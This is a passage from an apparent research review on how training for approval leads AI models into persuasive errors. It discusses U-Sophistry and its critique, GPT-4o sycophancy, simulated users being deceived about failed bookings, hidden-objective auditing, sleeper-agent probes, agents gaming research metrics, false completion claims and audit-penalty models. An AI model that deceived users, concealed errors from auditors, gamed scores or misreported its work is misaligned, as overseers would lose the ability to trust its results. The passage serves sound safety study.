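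To judge the results, the team hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Unlike auditors' ratings, their verdicts did not serve as a training reward. The readers had 3 minutes per answer and could see the passage on screen. The programmers had 10 minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The team had screened out candidates who agreed blindly or worked carelessly. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had written an output, and none judged the same question twice.

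| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase in this share therefore can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. After training, evaluators approved about two-thirds of these wrong answers in the reading task, which makes them persuasive errors.

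With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' error rate ended above 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. When half of all answers are correct, Youden's J equals 1 minus twice the error rate. About half were correct with the general reward model, so J fell from roughly 0.18 to 0.04. If the same share was correct with the task-specific model, J fell from 0.14 to −0.17. The evaluators came from the same group throughout. As in the three-kinds example, J fell because the outputs changed.

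Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible people or a drop in effort could explain the results. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained models, so the averages did not come from just a few people. The evidence is weakest for programming, where only ten people took part and the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.049. Evaluators also showed no sign of trying less hard on the trained models. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

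The team also trained comparison models with rewards for true correctness, measured by the answer key and the full set of tests. On 160 of the questions, these models gave more correct outputs than before, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' missed errors increased far less than under the proxy rewards. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the arguments remained unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval alone could have preferred those trained on the proxy rewards, even though they had not improved.

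### What made the wrong outputs convincing

The reading models invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented passages were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense, and evaluators noticed. After training, the invented passages fitted the argument, and the models also picked genuine quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. Their arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other, as they sometimes had before training, and the logical gaps were harder to find.

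The trained model also wrote less code that would crash on unusual inputs, which evaluators often looked for first when checking programs. Its wrong programs were more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. They typically wrote three to five tests, and the wrong programs could pass them all. In one example, the trained model's program convinced its evaluator but passed 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its clearer layout helped the evaluator find the mistake.

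Training removed many of the signs by which people recognise errors but left the errors in place. Even an auditor who knows this can't sort the outputs by style, because good work also has consistent arguments and quotations. Wen and colleagues could identify the persuasive errors because they had an answer key. They warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be misled too.

The team also tried to find the errors automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier probe had correctly ranked bad outputs above good ones 99.3 per cent of the time on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. On the models trained for approval, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after the team had tuned it.

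### A critique of the training set-up

The study was important because it claimed to use a standard training process. Earlier experiments had deliberately produced misleading models by instructing them to deceive or training them on bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues called their finding "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to extend the study and began by rerunning its code.

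A replication of the reading task with the general reward model reproduced the basic pattern, with the proxy reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers. The starting model supplied with the original code already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

The critics traced the problem to missing information. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's response, not the story. In most cases, then, the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, but the reward could still favour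 arguments that sounded good.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper mentions neither limitation. They are right about the shortened stories, but an appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. A reader could easily overlook that detail.

The critics then fixed the set-up. They gave both models the full story, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because the newer model can process longer texts. They also made the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the proxy reward increased. A training curve in their appendix runs from 36 to 70 per cent, so the exact starting point is unclear, but both sets of figures show a large improvement.

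Another of their runs, which is harder to interpret, kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This counts against their claim that the missing information alone caused the original decline. The change of model or of instructions must have contributed to the different result, but they did not test these separately. A rising reward with accuracy near chance is still concerning, because the original evaluators missed more errors under similar conditions. Only a new human study could show whether the arguments in this run had also become more convincing.

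The critics did no such study. They reran one of the three set-ups and left out the task-specific reward model, though they expect the same faults to affect it. For programming, they inspected the data and checked the starting model but did not repeat the training. They found that the code truncated roughly 30 to 35 per cent of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. They cite a tight computing budget, since each run with full stories used eight large processors for about three days.

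Wen and colleagues reply that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argue that people short of time can't check long documents, and that human judges in earlier experiments weren't given the full story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Wen and colleagues defend the shortened stories by saying that common training software truncates its inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They maintain that the deception was unintended because the training included no instruction to deceive, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

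Evaluators approved more of the wrong outputs after training, and nobody has challenged those measurements. But given the critique, the claim that standard training produced this effect does not hold up for the reading task. A competent developer would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about, and accuracy rose when the model had that text. The increases of about 24 points in missed errors are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training would do.

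The situation in the reading result can also occur in research. The model had to commit to an answer it usually couldn't know, and its reward came from a judge that couldn't check that answer. A research agent is in much the same position when it must say whether a safety method will work on a far more capable model, because the evidence can be missing even without a bug. The repaired run, by contrast, shows that training on an imperfect reward can greatly improve correctness when the agent can find the right answer and the judge has the material to recognise it.

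The programming result is better supported. Most problem descriptions were complete, and passing two tests is some evidence, though weak, that a program works. Truncation seems unlikely to explain the rise in missed errors from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent, although nobody has ruled it out. But the reward was a rule that the researchers wrote to imitate the evaluators' habits, so the result shows what can happen when a reward depends only on what auditors usually check. It is weaker evidence about reward models that learn from auditors' ratings, and it is based on ten evaluators and small models that are now old.

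*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides similar evidence. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80 per cent. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased the frequency of all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and statements that are literally true but create a false impression. The experiment did not measure how often this language misled someone, which Wen and colleagues could do because they had answer keys.

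### Feedback from users

In the clearest case from a deployed product, the approval came from users, who rate a system while using it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

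OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update changed several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates their effects. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it does not show how much they contributed.

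OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model shows how a developer can miss the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the model's training reward, so any bias towards agreement in those ratings also affected the trial. The expert testers had less data but judged the model on a different basis.

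Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of reward under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users and give feedback. They repeatedly trained a small chat model to produce more of the conversations these simulated users liked and fewer of those they disliked. The model had already received safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

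One set-up resembles a research report that omits the decisive fact. A simulated user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the failure, so training taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

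In another set-up, people discussed personal problems with the model, and only 2 per cent of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from background information in the conversation, and it encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. An average over all users would barely change as a result. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which use different conversations, showed no difference from the original model.

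Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it did improve scores on the standard tests. The team also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the false claims of success but led the model to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

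These results all came from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulations were unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. They also cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, but Micah Carroll, who shared first authorship of the simulation study, later co-wrote the critique of that evidence. The simulation results therefore have less support from human evidence than Williams and colleagues believed in 2024, though the GPT-4o episode has since provided human evidence of a different kind.

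### Why paid auditing is different

User feedback and auditors' ratings are both forms of approval, but they reward different things. A thumbs-up usually means that a user liked a reply. The user may give it within seconds, before any bad advice has had consequences, and may have a personal stake in hearing a particular answer. An auditor's job is to decide whether work is correct. The developer can pay for accuracy, provide the code and data, and drop auditors who perform badly, as Wen and colleagues did with their evaluators. Results about flattery in chatbots therefore do not translate directly into error rates for audited research.

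Paid annotators and users also differ in how much information the model has about them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training normally has no information about which annotator will judge its output. It can't adapt to one person's weaknesses, so only errors that work on annotators in general earn reward. The researchers expect this to make paid annotators harder to exploit than users. The exception is an annotator who talks to the model before rating it, because the conversation reveals something about them.

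AI research may often fall under this exception. A researcher who sets an agent's task, comments on its drafts and then rates the final paper has told it a lot about what they believe and tend to check. The agent could then learn to write differently for an auditor who always reruns the code than for one who mainly reads the abstract. A developer can reduce this risk by having someone who took no part in the project rate the paper.

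### A model trained to please reward models

In all these experiments, training increased behaviour that had itself earned a high reward. A model could also learn the more general habit of doing whatever it expects its judge to like. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this.

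Researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and another was that answers score lower if they recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers generated articles, company memos and other documents that described these biases as real research findings, then trained a model further on those documents. They then rewarded the model for acting on 47 of the biases. The other five appeared in the documents but not in the rewarded examples.

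The model also began to act on the five biases that had been left out. The team repeated the experiment twice, leaving out different biases each time, and got similar results. Without the invented documents, the model did this far less, so it was evidently applying what it had read about reward models.

A further test used biases that were absent even from the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour answers formatted as code blocks, and then answered a question about an unrelated article. To check whether the model was copying any preference it read about, the researchers compared this with articles that attributed biases to other judges, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. During training, the model became more likely to adopt a new preference when the article attributed it to reward models.

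Marks and colleagues distinguish a model with a general habit of seeking approval from an ordinary model trained on human feedback, which may just repeat what earned rewards in the past. If a model only repeats what was rewarded, a new kind of persuasive error has to appear by chance before training can reinforce it. A model with the general habit could read about a weakness in peer review and exploit it in its next paper, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. Measuring how often auditors approve the agent's current errors would not reveal this ability.

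A deliberately trained model shows that known methods can produce a habit of seeking a judge's approval. It doesn't show how often the habit arises without such training, because the researchers gave the model information about the judge, trained it on tens of thousands of responses that exploited that information, and taught it to hide its objective. They chose biases that had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favoured them, so that the model's behaviour on the five it wasn't trained to exploit would be hard to explain in any other way. In ordinary training, the judge's preferences overlap with good work, and a model that seeks approval may look exactly like one that tries to be correct.

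The second use of such a model is to test methods of investigation, since its makers know what there is to find. Anthropic gave it to four teams who did not know how it differed from a normal model. The three teams with access to its training data discovered the invented documents and worked out the objective, in one case after a single researcher had spent 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. The researchers acknowledge that real training data would rarely state the cause so plainly, so the successful teams had an easier task than a developer would. Similarly, the probe that detected the sleeper agent failed on the models trained for approval, so methods that find planted faults still need to be tested on faults that nobody planted.

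## Recognising wrong results in AI-conducted research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that future agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even without intending sabotage. Experiments with current agents support some parts of this forecast and count against others.

### A false safety assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer who uses each generation of agents to study the safety of the next. This work leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. They use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment looks good enough, the developer deploys the new agent and has it work on its successor's assessment, so a mistake at one stage can affect every later one.

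They assume that the first agent isn't scheming, which excludes sabotage, and they set aside the case where everybody knows that nobody has found a way to make the next agent safe. That leaves the case where the research has failed but the developer believes it has succeeded.

AI-conducted research can reach a wrong conclusion in two ways. An agent may make a mistake in a single study, as in the deception paper. Or each study may be sound within its stated uncertainty, and the mistake comes from combining the studies as if they were independent. Both involve fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful agent the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it takes it, so they measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and then have to judge how much they can infer about the agent from a good result.

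Science copes with bad judgement because later work tends to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The 18-year delay endangered nobody, but a developer who trusts a mistaken safety assessment of an AI agent may discover the mistake only when the agent does harm after deployment.

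Developers get some warning because they can watch weaker agents first, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. But they worry that methods which work on weaker agents may stop working on stronger ones, and results from weaker agents can't show whether this will happen.

### Why the errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also make systematic errors, so much of the case against automation depends on agents' errors being harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this, some stronger than others.

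The best-supported reason is optimization pressure, since training on auditors' ratings leaves mostly the errors that auditors miss. Human researchers also work for approval, because they need good reviews to publish and get jobs. But a researcher who publishes a wrong result may lose their reputation when somebody fails to replicate it, whereas an agent may be rated thousands of times without anyone trying to replicate its results. This reason applies only to agents that learn from such ratings. The support for it so far is a statistical argument about selection and small experiments such as the 2024 study with reading and programming tasks.

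Agents may also make alien mistakes, which don't resemble human ones and so escape reviewers who look for the usual faults. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and a model that sees the file name could work out the test's purpose. Few human researchers would make this mistake, so few reviewers would look for it, although anyone who thought of it could fix it in seconds. The wording of a test could also reveal its purpose, since models can recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for most people. On the other hand, an error can stand out because it is strange, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

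Some arguments may be impossible for people to follow. A safety method for systems far beyond human ability might rest on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns that an agent has found in vast amounts of data. A developer could refuse to approve any argument that no person understands. This would avoid approving arguments with errors that no one could find, but it would also reject correct work.

Agents can also produce research faster than people can check it, and reviewers in a hurry catch fewer mistakes. A developer can examine only the studies that matter for a decision, but if an agent picks those studies, the developer is trusting the agent's judgement of what matters. Agents may eventually design the measures of success too, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every study that optimizes for it.

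Finally, agents may repeat one another's mistakes. Copies of a model share weights, training data and training methods, so they probably share blind spots. Human researchers also share assumptions, as believers in the aether did, but their training and experience usually differ more. One advantage of shared mistakes is that someone who finds one knows where to look for others.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

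Shared mistakes do the most damage when someone combines evidence from several papers. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers by agents, each giving some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers fail, and scheming is much more likely than it seemed.

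The example has no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose the probability of scheming is 50 per cent before anyone reads the papers, and a harmless agent is twice as likely as a scheming one to produce a reassuring paper. If the papers are independent, each reassuring paper halves the odds of scheming.

Now let *q* be the probability that the shared assumption is false. If it is false, a scheming agent produces reassuring papers just as often as a harmless one, whose results don't depend on the assumption. After *n* reassuring papers, the odds of scheming are

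$$\text{odds}=(1-q)\,2^{-n}+q$$

With *q* at 10 per cent, the probability of scheming changes as follows:

| Reassuring papers | If the papers are independent | If they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 9.1% |

After ten papers, a reader who treats them as independent underestimates the probability by a factor of more than 90. Another ninety papers of the same kind would barely lower the probability, but one that doesn't rely on the assumption would lower it from 9.2 to 4.8 per cent. A developer in this position should therefore seek a different kind of evidence before seeking more of the same.

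An auditor who rates one paper at a time can't catch this problem, because each paper may deserve approval. Ratings of separate papers therefore give an agent no reason to vary its assumptions. If auditors like a particular theory, training may even make the agent rely on it more.

Safety engineers sometimes map which pieces of evidence depend on which, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing their methods. A map helps only with the dependencies that someone has noticed, and others will remain unknown. A group of papers can also depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

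### When agents raised the score but missed the aim

Anthropic has run two large experiments on research problems where a numerical score shows whether an idea has worked. In the earlier one, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

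The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares three levels of accuracy:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{method}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}}-P_{\text{weak}}}$$

*P*(weak) is the weak teacher's accuracy, *P*(strong) is the accuracy of the strong model, or student, after training on correct labels, and *P*(method) is the student's accuracy with the new method. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well with the teacher's flawed labels as it would with correct ones. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the student would score 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

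Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved judging which of two chat replies is better, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents optimized a metric by submitting predictions, seeing the score and trying again, and nobody trained them on ratings of their ideas.

The researchers wanted a general way for a weak teacher to bring out a strong student's abilities, but agents could raise the score without finding one. In the mathematics and programming versions of the task, they got the correct labels without using the teacher or the student's abilities. They also kept the luckiest of many random variations and, in some cases, learned about the answers from the scoring process. None of the researchers had predicted this, and the agents found new shortcuts after the team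 tried to block the old ones.

Testing on different data, the usual safeguard, didn't expose the patterns agents had found in the mathematics and programming data, because methods that exploited those patterns also did well on the separate questions meant to reveal them. The team therefore let the agents search only on the chat task, then tested whether their ideas carried over to the other two. The best idea worked on both, which is good evidence that it captured something real. A second worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

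The 0.97 figure needs some caution because agents could submit as often as they liked and so learned from the test data. Anthropic also took an idea with a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their set-up was at fault and that the idea could still work.

These results support the worry about alien mistakes, since the people who built the tests did not foresee how agents would get round them. But the team did discover the shortcuts, and found that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. The researchers expect that agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to check if developers reward only outcomes.

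The experiment is also relevant to shared mistakes, because agents that chose their own directions soon settled on the same few, such as training a model on its own predictions. When the researchers gave each agent a different direction, the agents kept exploring different ideas and scored higher. Instructions can therefore make agents' methods less similar, though copies of one model may still share less visible assumptions.

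### A stricter test on ten safety problems

In the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained the model for about 30 minutes per idea and received a combined score from three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by excelling on another.

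These agents also optimized a metric, but the researchers checked the results more carefully. For each fault, they held back a benchmark that the agents never saw or were told about, and in all ten cases the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it. Because they then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they tested the chosen ones again with Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates conversations that might bring out bad behaviour. The chosen methods reduced bad behaviour for almost every fault and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimizing on a single benchmark, however, didn't produce results that carried over.

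Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, after up to eight hours' work each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents because people couldn't see results and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

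Starting the agents in the Anthropic study from human ideas did not improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas when agents create benchmarks. The findings are compatible because the agents in the Anthropic study began with benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked.

The agents again converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95 per cent trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. The agents also shared a survey of that literature and read one another's results. On two of the faults, however, the agents switched approach when another worked better.

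To protect the models' general abilities, the researchers rejected any method whose scores fell clearly below the original model's. With about 200 test questions, this check could detect only falls of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. An appendix to the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each method passed because its fall was within the margin of error, so a reader can see this weakness only by looking at the results for all ten faults together.

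If the scores had changed only by chance, with rises and falls equally likely, all ten would have fallen about once in 1,024 times. That figure overstates the evidence for a real loss, because the tests shared questions and some models, but a real loss is still the likelier explanation. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. An auditor who approved the ten results one by one would have missed that all of them fell.

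A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) for breaking the rules, mostly because the agent had re-run an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. However, the figure counts only the violations that the monitor caught, and the monitor may share blind spots with the agents because both were Claude Opus 4.8.

In the final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Petri was no longer an independent test in this trial, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself.

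The study gives good evidence that agents can do useful safety research when a suitable measurement exists. It doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because their argument is about work that has no such measurement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Optimizing a number doesn't always make agents more inclined to game it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a numerical grade to choose which successive versions of an agent to keep. It then measured reward hacking, or raising a score without achieving what the score should measure, on 38 programming cases that weren't used in the selection. The first version did this in 21 cases (55 per cent) and two later versions in 15 (39 per cent) and 12 (32 per cent), compared with 39 per cent for an agent designed by people. The sample is small, and the researchers can't say which changes caused the decline.

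### Two papers that experts rejected

Open-ended research has no such score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They gave each question to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing, and asked for a paper worth publishing. They only prompted the agents, with no training on ratings and no metric to optimize. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results:

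| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial directions were close to those of the original researchers. But they tested their hypotheses on small data sets they had picked by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000.

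The reviewers noticed these faults, so the errors weren't persuasive, at least to them. This counts against assuming that errors in today's AI research usually look convincing. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Unlike most auditors, the reviewers had spent months on the same question, so their reviews are the closest thing to an expert audit in any of these experiments. But they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider the papers too poor for it to matter much. With only two papers, the study can't show how often an auditor with one free afternoon would have approved such work. Nor does it show what agents would write after training on ratings, because that training would affect the same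 faults the reviewers noticed.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including another agent, and no reviewer recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, so an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily miss the same faults as an AI researcher. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and left the weak research as it was. If auditors rated a paper higher for its added caveats, training would reinforce adding caveats without fixing the experiment.

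Finding exactly where research has gone wrong may be harder than seeing that it is poor. *Aligning Autoresearch* introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests how well agents locate hacks, and finds that current agents don't do this well enough.

Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, but this is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds. In 2025 the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They disclosed all three, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many cheaply generated papers and mention only the accepted ones. This would select for reviewers' approval even if no model were trained to get it. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. The NeurIPS comparison of two committees implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

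### High review scores for flawed papers

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from an existing paper and its code, proposes an improvement, tests it and writes a new paper. An automatic reviewer called DeepReviewer gave the system's papers a score of 5.75, against 2.75 to 3.30 for three earlier systems. But the researchers found important limitations when they checked the papers for invented content, and reviewers for a conference for AI-generated research also found important limitations.

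The risks they report include gaming of review scores, trouble interpreting results and difficulty detecting fabricated descriptions, where the text doesn't match what the system did. An auditor who reads only the paper may not notice the mismatch. This is the problem of partial observation again, in a system that its developers only prompted.

Although nobody trained the system on approval, a metric did steer its experiments. After getting an idea to run, the system makes up to 50 attempts at improving it and stops when one beats the original method. Suppose that a worthless change has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to beat the original through luck. In 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one does so is

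$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real attempts build on one another, so the true risk could be higher or lower. But the calculation shows how a paper could report its final experiment accurately and still reach a wrong conclusion. To judge the result, an auditor would need to know about the failed attempts or see the method tested again on new data.

### False reports on impossible tasks

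Other failures take no expertise to recognise. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, in which developers report tests of their models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. The two rates measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both developers have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

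The figures measure how finished models responded to prompts and don't show whether training on human approval, training on automatic tests or something else produced the behaviour. Impossible tasks are also an extreme case, so neither 45 nor 29 per cent is an estimate of the share of ordinary research that is dishonest.

Still, research questions often can't be answered with the available evidence. In those cases, as with a program that is impossible to write, the honest output is an admission of failure. Whether an agent learns to admit failure depends partly on how auditors rate that admission compared with a confident answer.

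## Deciding how to penalise the errors that auditors catch

A developer who discovers the phrase-counting script will want similar papers to earn less reward in future. The developer could examine some outputs thoroughly and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the examination finds an error. The agent can avoid this penalty by making fewer errors or by making errors that the examination misses.

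The reward alone does not distinguish between correcting an error and replacing it with one that auditors miss. Suppose one revised paper checks its script against hand-labelled answers, while another makes a different mistake that auditors seldom notice. Neither loses any reward, so training reinforces both. The second revision amounts to concealment, even if the agent has no notion of hiding anything.

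### When honest work pays

Suppose every output gets a cheap score, such as a quick rating or a reward model's prediction. Honest, correct outputs score *s* on average, and wrong outputs of some kind score *s* + *g*, where *g* is the advantage they get from looking better than they are. The developer also sends a random share *q* of all outputs to an expert audit and subtracts *L* from the reward of each output that the audit flags. The audit flags a wrong output with probability *d*, the detection rate, and an honest one with probability *f*, the false-alarm rate. The average rewards are

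$$\text{honest: } s-qLf,\qquad \text{wrong: } s+g-qLd$$

Honest work therefore earns more if

$$qL(d-f)>g$$

The expert audit fails a share *d* of wrong outputs and a share *f* of honest ones, so *d* − *f* is its Youden's J.

For example, suppose the developer audits one output in ten (*q* = 0.1), with a penalty of 4, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.2 for wrong outputs. If the audit catches 80 per cent of errors, the left side is 0.1 × 4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which exceeds 0.2, so honesty is the better strategy. That is no longer true at 40 per cent, where the left side is only 0.12. The break-even detection rate is 60 per cent.

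The detection rate can fall from 0.8 to 0.4 even if the auditors don't change, just as J fell in the three-kinds example once the plain errors were gone. The inequality has to hold for each kind of error separately, and an initial average of 0.8 doesn't show that it does.

The table compares average rewards for several kinds of output, leaving out *s*, which is common to all of them:

| Output | Average reward at *L* = 4 | Average reward at *L* = 8 |
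|---|---|---|
| Honest work | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Error with a detection rate of 0.8 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| Error with a detection rate of 0.4 | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Error with a detection rate of 0.15 | +0.14 | +0.08 |

At the lower penalty, an agent that makes the first kind of error gains 0.08 by becoming honest and 0.16 by switching to the second kind. Doubling the penalty makes honesty the better of those two options, with a gain of 0.36 against 0.32. But it also raises the gain from switching to errors that auditors catch only 15 per cent of the time, from 0.26 to 0.52. A heavier penalty strengthens the incentives both to be honest and to conceal, and which incentive is stronger depends on how detectable the agent's least detectable available error is.

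### More audits, heavier penalties or better audits

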